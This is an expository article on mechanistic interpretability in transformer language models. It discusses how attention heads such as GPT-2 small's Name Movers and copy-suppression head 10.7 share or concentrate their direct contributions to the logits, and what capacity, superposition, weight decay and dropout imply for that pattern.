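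The three positive heads are the Name Movers. On average, they put 59 per cent of their attention on the correct name. The more a head attends to a name, the more it writes in that name's output direction, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for all three heads, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The two negative heads attend to the same names, but their OV matrices write in the opposite direction. With the sign of the matrix flipped, the name was among the top five 98 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for an average head.

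On this task, a few heads clearly dominate the direct effect on the output. It is harder to say how strongly, because Wang and colleagues plot the effects without tabulating them, and path-patching effects can't be converted into a rank-1 share of DLA scores.

### Heads that determine the answer without writing it

The full circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 heads, most of which write little or nothing to the logits. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit looks like this:

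| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do | Direct effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before | None |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" | None |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" | None |
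| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" | Small |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Copy "Mary" | Large, positive |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of "Mary" | Large, negative |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Last token | Copy names mainly when the Name Movers fail | Small |

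The heads marked "None" write to the residual stream at earlier positions, but the model computes the logits for the next word from the residual stream at the last position. Their output can reach that position only if a head in a later layer moves it there.

The answer still depends heavily on these heads and on the S-Inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues ran the 26-head circuit on its own, replacing all other heads with their averages, and then removed one class of heads at a time. The circuit's logit difference fell from 2.62 to 0.24 without the S-Inhibition heads, to 0.60 without the Duplicate Token heads, to 0.97 without the Induction heads and to 1.31 without the Previous Token heads. Their main comparison implies a higher starting value for the same circuit, roughly 3.1, so these figures are better for judging which classes matter than for exact sizes.

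The S-Inhibition heads can even reverse the answer. They pass on two signals about the repeated name, namely where it first occurred and which name it is. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. With both reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Across six combinations of signals, a simple sum fitted the results with a mean error of 7 per cent of the normal logit difference:

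$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}} .$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the name signal is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. The position of the repeated name therefore counts for more than twice as much as its identity.

Changing the prompt supports the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, such as "Mary had a good day", both names occurred twice and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. The wrong name then had the higher logit 23 per cent of the time. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

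Direct contribution on IOI is thus concentrated in five heads, while at least 13 others determine which name those five act on.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why some heads lower the logit of the right answer, based on a study of head 10.7 on ordinary web text. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and", the next word should be "war". Earlier components raise the logit of "love" because words that have appeared once often appear again. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit. This makes "war" more likely, even if the head does nothing to raise the logit of "war" itself.

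The evidence comes partly from the weights of head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's output for each token in the vocabulary, assuming it attended only to that token. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also gave the head a query made from each token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the query matched the same token's key better than any other. The head's weights therefore lead it to attend to words that the model is about to repeat and to lower their logits.

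To see how much of the head's behavior this accounts for, they stripped the head down to the mechanism. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of an attended token, and only for the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point. They then compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's, and did the same after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The share explained is

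$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{average}}},$$

where each $D$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result was 76.9 per cent. Most of the head's effect on the loss also runs straight to the logits, so direct contribution is an unusually good guide to what this head does.

Copy suppression explains the negative scores on IOI. After the Name Movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary", a name that appears in the context, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit, but not enough to change the answer. McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads' behavior on IOI depends entirely on the Name Movers, so a concentration statistic based on absolute values would overstate how many separate sources the answer has if it counted all five heads as independent contributors.

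Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's logit on IOI, but the same behavior helps elsewhere. Most of the model's heads make its predictions more confident, while 10.7 makes them less confident. Without 10.7's direct contribution, the model goes from overconfident on balance to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues do not know whether such heads form because of this effect on confidence. They also consider the possibility that the heads form to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

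### A false statement against a known fact

The same heads appear in a task that doesn't involve people's names. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the context or recall "Apple" from training. It favored the false answer on 96 per cent of the prompts.

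For each head, Ortu and colleagues subtracted its contribution to the true answer's logit from its contribution to the false answer's. Both logits rise to about 15 by the final layer, and the subtraction removes this shared growth. Attention layers contributed more to the difference than MLP layers, and the first five layers contributed almost nothing.

A few heads stood out on each side. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favored the false answer. The first three are Name Movers from IOI, and 10.10 is a Backup Name Mover. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 together supplied 65 per cent of layer 9's contribution, compared with the 17 per cent that two heads would supply if all 12 contributed equally. In layer 7, heads 7.2 and 7.10 supplied 75 per cent of the layer's contribution. These are shares within a single layer, so they do not show how much any one head contributes to the whole network's preference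 for the false answer.

Across the whole network, head 11.10 supplied 37 per cent of all negative contributions and head 10.7 supplied 33 per cent. No matter how the other heads split the remaining 30 per cent, the effective number of negative heads is between about 3.0 and 4.1. By any reasonable standard, a few heads dominate the negative contributions.

Like the heads that favor the false answer, these two heads attend mainly to "Google", but they lower its logit, and by more than any other head does. They do little to raise the logit of "Apple", so they do not supply the fact. At the level of individual heads, the contest is mostly between copying and copy suppression rather than between copying and recall. The concentrated contributions on the "factual" side are therefore weak evidence of how the model recalls facts.

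Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' study and found a fault in its data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues assembled a set of 6,098 prompts that met this criterion and still found the same specialised heads, so the main result does not depend on the error.

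They then ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than sixty times the size of GPT-2 small, and found much less specialisation. One head, 27.20, contributed heavily to the false answer, while the contributions to the true answer were spread over several heads. A single statistic over all heads would hide this contrast. Llama also differs from GPT-2 small in architecture and training data, so its size may not be the cause of the difference in specialisation.

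### Factual recall as a sum of several sources

Recall follows a different pattern when the prompt contains no false statement to copy or suppress. *Summing Up the Facts* studied how models complete known facts about a subject and found several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up. None is enough alone to produce the right answer, but together they produce it fairly reliably. The paper calls this the "additive motif".

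Contributions from several sources can add up to a correct prediction even when no single source is enough. Suppose a model has to complete "The Louvre is in the country of". One source adds 2 to the logits of words associated with the Louvre, such as "France", "Paris" and "art". Another adds 2 to the logits of countries, such as "France", "Italy" and "Japan". Either source alone leaves "France" tied with other words. Together they raise its logit to 4 while the others stay at 2, which makes "France" about seven times as probable as each of them. Each source supplies half of the answer's logit, so neither dominates, and removing either one would bring back the tie.

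The finding concerns mechanisms, each of which might depend on a single strong head or a dozen weak ones, so the additive motif alone does not determine the rank-1 share. The motif does rule out the arrangement seen on IOI, where several heads perform the same copying step and any one of them could in principle favor the right name. The paper also used a small set of facts. It reports that looking beyond a narrow circuit uncovered mechanisms that earlier work on recall had missed, which suggests that other short lists of important heads may be incomplete.

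The number of heads found to be involved in recall also varies between studies. Yu and colleagues (2023), who used prompts about capital cities, found more heads that promote the true answer than Ortu and colleagues did, including some in early layers. Ortu and colleagues suggest that they may have found fewer, more specialised heads because their prompts covered a broader range of topics. That is plausible, since a head that helps only with capitals would have little effect on an average over many subjects.

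### How the task affects the pattern

In IOI and the redefinition prompts, the answer already appears at one position in the context, so a head can supply the whole answer in one step by attending to that position and copying the token. In recall, the answer isn't in the context. The model has to combine what it has stored about the subject with information about what kind of answer fits the sentence, and different components can provide these.

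GPT-2 small has the same 144 heads whatever the prompt, so its size alone cannot explain why its contributions would be concentrated on one task and spread out on another. Wang and colleagues also ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much each head raised the logit of the correct next token. The two clearest induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, were among the 20 largest contributors. Most of the Name Movers and Backup Name Movers also raised this logit, while the negative heads lowered it. The contribution seems to be spread over more heads here than on IOI, although both tasks consist of copying from the context. Copying a single name to complete a fixed kind of sentence may be especially likely to concentrate the contribution in a few heads.

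Researchers also chose most of these tasks because they expected to find a clean circuit. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because a simple algorithm solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it again because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and the circuit is already known. It reports that GPT-2 small answers about 80 per cent of its prompts correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases. The 80 per cent figure may be lower because it counts a prompt as a failure when the model ranks another word above both names.

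McDougall and colleagues' work on head 10.7 is the main exception because it covers ordinary text, but it describes one head, not how contributions divide among all of them. In other studies, modest changes to the prompts alter the results. When Dotsinski and colleagues rewrote the second sentence of the redefinition prompts as a question, so that the model could no longer just finish a repeated sentence, the false answer's logit fell markedly. They also found that vehicles and computing made up more than half of the original prompts, and that in some categories the subject's name already contained the true answer. Ortu and colleagues had raised the share of true answers to about half by strengthening the attention of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that this did not work in subject areas with few prompts in the original data.

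## The view that limited capacity sets the pattern

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads to handle names, quotations, code, grammar and everything else in ordinary text. It seems plausible that this limit determines how the heads divide the direct contribution to the logits. But a shortage of heads could concentrate the contribution in single heads or spread it over many, depending on how severe the shortage is.

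If a model has roughly as many heads as functions to perform, a duplicate head takes the place of one that could perform another function. Suppose a model has four heads and could learn functions that lower the loss by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 nats, and that a second head for the most valuable function would lower it by another 0.02. Using a head for the duplicate instead of the fourth function would leave the loss 0.08 nats higher. If the model had a fifth head and nothing else to learn, the duplicate would lower the loss by 0.02 nats. A model that is short of heads should therefore have one head per function, and that head should supply most of the direct contribution whenever the function is needed. Duplicates should appear only in larger models.

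If functions far outnumber heads, each head has to perform several functions, and several heads may contribute to each function, so no head dominates the direct contribution to the logits. If this view is right, contributions should become more concentrated as models grow.

Limited capacity could explain a rank-1 share of 0.9 as well as one of 0.1, so it predicts little unless we also know how many functions the model has to fit in, and there is no agreed way to count them. GPT-2 small breaks the strict rule of one head per function, since three Name Movers copy the same name on the IOI task. Still, reducing a model's capacity can test whether heads are dedicated to single functions or functions are spread over several heads. The leading head should become more dominant in the first case and less dominant in the second.

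### Squeezing a model that adds seven

The addition experiments by Smithline and Mascioli come closest to such a test. They trained one-layer models with four heads and a residual width of 64 to add 7 to a three-digit number, one digit at a time, starting with the ones. For 593 + 7 = 600, the input is 3, 9, 5 and the output is 0, 0, 6, 0. Each output digit requires one of three operations: adding 7, adding a carried 1, or copying the digit unchanged. The models had no normalisation layer, so the direct contributions avoid the errors that come from freezing a normalisation scale.

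All the models had four heads and differed only in the MLP layer. The full version had 256 hidden units and the narrow version had 64. A third version used a mixture of experts, which splits the MLP into four blocks of 64 units and uses a router to send each token to one of them. It has about as many parameters as the full MLP, but each token can use only a quarter of the hidden units. The router normally learns during training, but in a fourth version Smithline and Mascioli froze it at its random starting weights.

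| MLP layer | Hidden units per token | Rank-1 share, tens and hundreds | Accuracy | Accuracy without MLP | Accuracy without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 256 | 0.29 | 100% | 11.9% | 32.3% |
| Narrow | 64 | 0.57 | 100% | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Mixture of experts, learned router | 64 | 0.63 | 100% | 44.3% | 16.8% |
| Mixture of experts, random router | 64 | 0.63 | 100% | 49.1% | 15.8% |

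All figures are averages over five seeds. In the full model, the rank-1 share at the tens and hundreds digits is close to the even split of 0.25. A share of 0.29 corresponds to between 3.7 and 4.0 effective heads (the inverse of the sum of squared shares), and a share of 0.63 to between 1.9 and 2.3. The chance level for four heads is a little under 0.5. The full model is much more even than chance, while the squeezed models are only moderately more concentrated.

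This appears to support the idea of dedicated heads, since one head was more dominant when capacity was lower. It also counts against smearing, at least in this model. Attention supplied about 40 per cent of the correct logit with the full MLP and about 60 per cent with the mixture of experts, so the same four heads supplied a larger share of the logit with the mixture of experts, but their contributions were less even.

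However, the case for a shortage of heads is weaker than it looks, because every version had enough capacity to solve the task perfectly. Smithline and Mascioli also trained models with either the attention layer or the MLP layer frozen at its random starting weights. Whichever layer they froze, the model reached 100 per cent with all four MLP types they tested this way. They therefore reject a strict capacity limit as the explanation. They conjecture that when the path through the MLP is narrow, gradient descent moves work into attention if attention can do it, and they compare this to dropout.

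Also, the MLP had less capacity, but the heads were neither fewer nor narrower. The results would look the same whether the extra work left the heads less room for duplicates or one head happened to learn most of that work. Varying the number of heads while keeping the MLP fixed would test the capacity explanation more directly.

The overflow digit is a further problem for this view, because one head already dominated it in the model with the full MLP, and squeezing the MLP did not raise that head's share further. This fourth digit is 1 for only 7 of the 1,000 inputs (993 to 999), whereas 700 inputs carry into the tens and 70 into the hundreds.

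Concentration also does not simply follow the amount of work that shifts to attention. Narrowing the MLP accounts for 0.28 of the 0.34 rise in the rank-1 share between the full MLP and the mixture of experts, but for only about a third of the rise in accuracy without the MLP. How much work shifts also depends on the task. In modular addition, which attention alone cannot compute in these models, accuracy without the MLP rose only from 1.3 to 7.5 per cent with the mixture of experts. When the models counted how often each token occurred in a sequence, accuracy without the MLP barely changed.

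### How heads can share a function

If a model has more functions than heads, some heads must take on several functions, but no function has to use several heads. For example, four heads could handle eight functions with two each, and a single head would still supply the whole contribution on every task. The argument for smearing therefore also relies on interference between functions in the same head.

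Like the head that handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", any head that attends to a given token writes the same vector whichever word is attending, and only the amount varies. One head therefore cannot write three different answers for three later words that all attend to the same earlier token, but two heads can. Let head 1 write logits of (5, 3, 0) for the answers X, Y and Z, and let head 2 write (0, 3, 5):

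| Correct answer | Attention of heads 1 and 2 to the earlier token | Logits for X, Y, Z | Rank-1 share for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 5, 3, 0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 5, 6, 5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0, 1 | 0, 3, 5 | 1.0 |

Two heads now perform three functions. Sharing the heads leaves Y with a smaller margin over its alternatives, 1 compared with 2 for X and Z. Attention superposition is an arrangement in which one function is spread over several heads and one head takes part in several functions. As the table shows, a model can use such an arrangement and still have one head dominate on some tasks.

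Heads can share a function even when the answer depends on several earlier tokens and the attending token never changes. In one example, a two-head model without an MLP layer sees two signal tokens, each 1, 2, 3 or 4, and has to give a different answer for each of the ten possible unordered pairs. Models trained on this task usually learn heads that each attend to only one signal token, whichever ranks higher in that head's fixed order. Head A might rank the tokens 2, 3, 4, 1, and head B 1, 4, 3, 2.

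If the input contains 3 and 4, head A attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 were present, so the other token must be 1, 3 or 4. The head therefore raises the logits of the answers for (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). Head B attends to 4, which rules out 1 as the other token, so it raises the logits of the answers for (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). Only the answer for (3, 4) gets a contribution from both heads. Each head supplies half of the correct logit, and removing either would leave a three-way tie. The same method identifies the right answer for all ten pairs.

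A single head can solve the task if it is at least four dimensions wide, because it can then attend to both tokens at once and keep each in a separate dimension. Models with two heads of width five usually learned to split the task between the heads, even though one head would have been enough. Finding shared functions in a model therefore does not prove that it lacked room for dedicated heads, although sharing looks like the result of having too few.

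### Evidence of sharing in language models

The toy models show that attention superposition is possible. It is harder to establish whether language models use it, because nobody has an independent list of the functions these models perform. Researchers have to infer the functions from the model's activity, and what they find depends partly on the tool they use.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* treats attention superposition as a hypothesis and introduces a tool called Lorsa to study it. Lorsa replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of units that each write along a single direction. The units are trained to reproduce the layer's output with as little squared error as possible. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and at most 64 of them can be active on any token.

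About a quarter of the learned units spread over several of the original heads. One raises the logit of "you" when that word followed the current token earlier in the text, and it draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. The paper also cites heads with several apparently unrelated behaviors, such as heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help with acronyms. It adds that an earlier study failed to interpret more than 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2.

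A head that nobody can interpret might be in superposition, or it might do something researchers haven't thought of. The "you" unit is also ambiguous, because heads 5.0 and 5.7 are both induction heads. A unit shared between them could be duplication, which is the opposite of what a shortage of heads should produce. The figure of 6,000 units is also a design choice. Twelve heads of width 64 can write along 768 independent directions, so any method that gives each direction its own unit will find more units than heads, whether or not the model is short of heads.

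*Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, tests sharing more directly. They trained a replacement for single attention layers of an 18-layer model, using 100,000 learned features. Each feature moves information with its own weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. They also trained a version that restricted each feature to one head. To reach the same error, the restricted version typically needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

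Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate update towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Their caution is warranted because a replacement that can mix attention patterns has more freedom than one that can't, and should fit better for that reason alone. But the size of the gap and the loss of interpretability suggest that the original heads are poor units for at least some functions. Induction was a partial exception, because the induction features relied mainly on known induction heads.

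Sharing may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one set of features on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and separate sets on each layer. The joint set needed about half as many active features for the same error. If one function uses heads in several layers, a count within a single layer will miss part of the sharing. But related information in two layers could come from duplication as well as superposition.

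Interference from limited capacity is easier to demonstrate for residual width than for the number of heads. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examines a one-layer model trained on real text, with four heads, a residual width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The direct path from the current token to the output would need a 4,096-by-4,096 table to give every pair of tokens an independent weight, but the path has only 256 dimensions. As a result, the largest weight from "IN" on this path raises the logit of "utions", which can only make predictions worse because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Nothing comparable is known about the model's four heads, which the study describes only as likely to be polysemantic (each having several unrelated functions).

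### Many narrow heads or a few wide ones

A layer can have more heads without having more parameters. If the residual width $D$ is divided evenly among $H$ heads, each head has width

$$d = \frac{D}{H},$$

and the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ contain $4D^2$ weights in total, whatever $H$ is. More heads give the layer more attention patterns, but each head can move fewer numbers from one position to another.

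Using more, narrower heads can change the rank-1 share without changing what the layer computes. Suppose a layer of width 128 has to move 16 numbers from an earlier position. With 8 heads of width 16, one head can move them all. With 32 heads of width 4, the layer needs four heads that attend to the same position, and an even split gives a rank-1 share of 0.25. With 128 heads of width 1, it needs sixteen, and the share falls to about 0.06. A contribution spread across several heads could therefore mean that each head is too narrow, even if the layer has plenty of heads.

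In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of width 128 with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads. In the first task, which used one-layer models, the input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits records whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The main difficulty is learning which three to attend to. In the second task, which used four-layer models, each cell in a row changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbors, under a rule the model has to infer from earlier rows.

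Many narrow heads generally did better than a few wide ones, but only up to a point that depended on the task. With 128 heads of width 1, the model could still solve the first task, but it learned the second much more slowly and ended with a slightly higher loss on it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that heads need some width on the second task to store information about the rule.

Another experiment suggests that models with few heads have enough capacity to carry out the solution but have difficulty learning it. Baherwani and colleagues added a bias to the attention scores that favored the correct positions, and models then learned the first task almost at once. On the second task, with rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps without such a bias and learned immediately with it. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head learns independently, so extra heads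 improve the odds that one of them finds a useful pattern.

The sweep measured loss, not direct contributions, so it doesn't show whether the leading head's share falls as the number of heads grows. The one sign of sharing comes from a one-layer model with 8 heads, where the loss on the first task dropped suddenly when two heads jointly learned the attention pattern for a single output bit.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for sharing among heads in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They took the checkpoint at which a model first completed a given prompt correctly and copied its attention patterns, head by head, into the checkpoint just before it to find which heads were responsible for the improvement. No single head accounted for it, and transferring the patterns of more heads raised the correct token's probability further. But the heads often had complementary roles,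 like the previous-token and induction heads in two-layer models, so perhaps only one of them writes the answer to the logits.

### Idle heads

If a shortage of heads sets the pattern, a model should not leave many of them unused. Several studies report that GPT-2-style models do.

Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, measured how varied each head's attention is. They arranged a head's attention weights in a matrix with one row per position. If every position attends in the same way, for example always to the first token, the rows are identical and the matrix has rank one. For real heads, they used an approximate rank, the number of components needed to capture 90 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values. They averaged this over 100 sequences of 100 tokens and took the highest value in each layer.

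In a 12-layer GPT-2 small that Sanyal and colleagues trained, the average was 8.4 for layers 1 to 4, 9.5 for layers 5 to 8, and only 1.2 for layers 9 to 12. Even the most varied heads in the last four layers therefore had attention patterns close to rank one. Many deep layers in GPT-2 medium, large and extra-large looked the same. The researchers call such layers "lazy layers".

A low rank doesn't prove that a head is idle. Suppose a head attends to the first token from 90 of 100 positions and does something different and useful at each of the other ten. The pattern shared by the 90 positions captures 90 per cent of the total, so the head gets a rank of one. Copying heads may well behave like this, since the next word in ordinary text is usually not a name or part of a repeated phrase. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, all the Name Movers are in the last three layers, within the part of the network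 that looked idle in the retrained model.

A second experiment strengthens the case. Sanyal and colleagues built four-layer models from different parts of the trained 12-layer model and trained each for another 100,000 steps. The model that started from layers 9 to 12 did about as well as one that started from random weights, while those that started from earlier layers did better. Losing the input they were trained on probably doesn't alone explain why the late layers transferred badly, because layers 5 to 8 also lost their usual input and still transferred well.

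Sanyal and colleagues also found that a 16-layer version of GPT-2 Medium, started from the early layers of the trained 24-layer model and then trained further, reached the same validation loss as the original. An 18-layer version of GPT-2 Large likewise matched the 36-layer original. Under this training setup, the larger models had more layers, and therefore more heads, than they needed to reach that loss.

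That is a serious problem for the idea that every head is needed, but an idle head isn't necessarily surplus. Sanyal and colleagues argue mathematically that when a head's attention collapses to rank one, the gradients give its query and key matrices almost no training signal. The head might then stay idle even if the model could use it.

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, makes this argument for BLOOM, a family of open language models. In four versions with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, between 31 and 44 per cent of heads put most of their attention on the first token. Schallon calls these heads dormant, whereas many researchers consider them redundant because removing them usually does little harm. Schallon attributes their behaviour to ALiBi, BLOOM's method of encoding position, which lowers a head's attention score for a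 token in proportion to its distance. Each head has its own fixed slope for this reduction, and the collapsed heads cluster at the high end of the numbering within each layer.

The heads that collapsed have the weakest distance penalties, so steep penalties cannot be the reason for the collapse, although Schallon attributes it to them. In the study's 1.7-billion-parameter model, the slope is 0.7071 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15. A token 100 positions back therefore loses 70.7 from its attention score in head 0, which all but rules it out, and only 0.39 in head 15. With such weak penalties, the collapsed heads can always attend to the first token. ALiBi may well influence which heads collapse in some other way.

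To test whether this model's collapsed heads could be useful, Schallon gave them new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero, and trained them while keeping almost everything else fixed. The number of heads classed as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. "Healthy" means little more than not putting most attention on the first token, so the increase doesn't show that the heads became useful. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 other prompts.

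A version retrained on general web text did improve on held-out web text, from 32.42 to 29.30, but got worse on the 12 prompts. Schallon attributes the losses to specialisation in the new training text. That may be right, but the gains could have the same cause. When Schallon also reset 18 heads in another column, 14 of them healthy, training perplexity briefly fell further, to 12.70. Evidently, retraining heads on a small body of text can lower error on that text even if most of the added heads were already active.

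The BLOOM experiment therefore shows that collapsed heads can learn to attend elsewhere, but not that the model had too few working heads without them. If the collapsed heads were stuck rather than unneeded, limited capacity could still explain the pattern, provided that capacity includes only the heads that training left usable. The limit would then depend on how training went as well as on the size of the model.

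## The view that training gives no reason to keep spare heads

A model can have room for duplicate heads and still not develop any. Ordinary training lowers the loss of the intact model and never removes a head, so a second head that does the same job as the first brings no benefit as long as the first one works. On this view, each function should end up in one head or a few, whether the model has 144 heads or several thousand. The dominant heads in GPT-2 small would then not show whether the model is short of heads.

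McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model can repair itself after an ablation, which looks to them like a waste of parameters because the model is never ablated in normal use. Wang and colleagues also think gradient descent is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but they add that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study a single task. Two heads may copy the same name on IOI prompts but do different jobs on other text, so that each lowers the loss somewhere. The three Name Movers are therefore compatible with the view that training gives no reason to keep spare heads.

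This view differs most clearly from the capacity explanation in its predictions for larger models. Under the capacity explanation, larger models would have enough heads to allow duplicates, but if training never rewards duplicates, they should stay rare at any size.

### Why indifference does not remove duplicates

Training can leave a second head in use even when nothing rewards keeping it. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of two heads' contributions to a logit, and the best sum is 3. Splits of 3 and 0, 2 and 1, or 1.5 and 1.5 all give the same loss. If training adjusted the two contributions directly, each step would change both by the same amount, so two heads that started at zero would finish with 1.5 each. The rank-1 share would be 0.5, although nothing in the loss favored using two heads. Predicting that one head will dominate requires some further pressure against sharing.

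Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a simple model where redundant heads are a disadvantage. In each sequence, one token carries a signal and the others are pure noise. A single attention layer, which averages the outputs of its heads, has to output the token with the signal. Early in training, the heads are near-duplicates and all move together towards the average signal. They separate later, as they learn the remaining directions of the signal from strongest to weakest. In one simulation with two heads, the shared movement took about one unit of training time and the separation began after about ten.

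Redundant heads raise the loss here because standard softmax attention weights always sum to one. A head that doesn't match the signal in a given sequence still has to attend to something, so it writes noise. Giving each head a fixed output weight only partly helps, because the same head may be useful on another sequence. Sagitova and colleagues got lower errors with versions of softmax that let a head switch off on particular inputs.

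Spare heads may not do the same harm in language models. Heads there can nearly switch off by attending to the first token and writing almost nothing, as induction heads do when they find no match. Sagitova and colleagues also point to another solvable model, for in-context regression, where redundant heads become harmless in the limit. Their main model gives every head's output the same weight, so it can't show whether one head would take over most of the writing.

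### Weight decay favors one head

A more general pressure comes from weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights to the loss. This penalty favors concentration, as a short calculation shows. (This calculation and the one on dropout below are the author's own.)

A head's output depends on the matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ only through their product, and many pairs of matrices give the same product at different cost. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, build on a known result about the cheapest pair:

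$$\min_{W_O W_V = W_{OV}} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_O\|^2 + \|W_V\|^2\right) = \|W_{OV}\|_* .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of its singular values. The same holds for the QK product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that at every local minimum of the penalised loss, the pair of matrices has the smallest penalty possible for its product. They also show that under idealised training with bounded weights, any excess over that smallest penalty shrinks exponentially.

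Now let $k$ heads attend to the same token and share one write equally. Each needs only $1/k$ of the OV product, and the nuclear norm shrinks in proportion, so together they cost as much as one head. The cost of attention cannot be divided this way. A head finds the right token by giving it a higher score than the others, and every head that attends there needs the full gap between the scores. The total cost is

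$$C(k) = \|W_{OV}\|_* + k\,\|W_{QK}\|_* .$$

If the two norms are 10 and 6, the total penalty is 16 for one head, 22 for two and 34 for four. The heads could reduce the QK penalty by attending less sharply and writing more strongly, but a single head could do the same, and for any given sharpness it would incur the QK penalty once instead of $k$ times.

The calculation has two exceptions. If a second head already attends to the right token for some other function, it can take over part of the write without any change to its QK weights. A write that needs more than 64 dimensions won't fit in a single head of GPT-2 small, so several heads have to share it, regardless of the QK weights each one needs.

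The penalty can also eliminate small contributions instead of just shrinking them. Kobayashi and colleagues analyze a simple linear network in which a product of two matrices has to fit a target. With a penalty strength of 0.5 and a target with singular values 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the product ends up with 0.5, 0.1 and 0, because the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each value and sets any value below 0.5 to zero. A single matrix under the same penalty would keep all three values and divide each by 1.5. Because attention uses products of matrices, a function that lowers the loss only slightly may disappear from a head.

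Language models are often trained with AdamW, an optimiser whose weight decay only approximates this penalty. AdamW rescales the gradient step separately for each weight, but its decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction. The trained weights therefore don't exactly minimise the loss plus a squared penalty, and $C(k)$ is only a guide. Kobayashi and colleagues nevertheless found that decay of this kind lowered the rank of the attention products, and they found signs of the same effect in the weights of LLaMA 2. They also found that it can make language models worse, so the pressure can be strong enough to interfere with minimising the loss. They didn't measure how heads divide the work, so the preference for a single head remains a prediction.

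### Dropout favors several heads

When dropout is applied to attention during training, it sets each attention weight to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining weights by $1-p$ to keep the average unchanged. A head that puts all its attention on one token therefore writes nothing with probability $p$. When this happens, training has in effect removed the head for that prediction. The argument that training gives no reason to keep spare heads assumes that heads are never removed during training.

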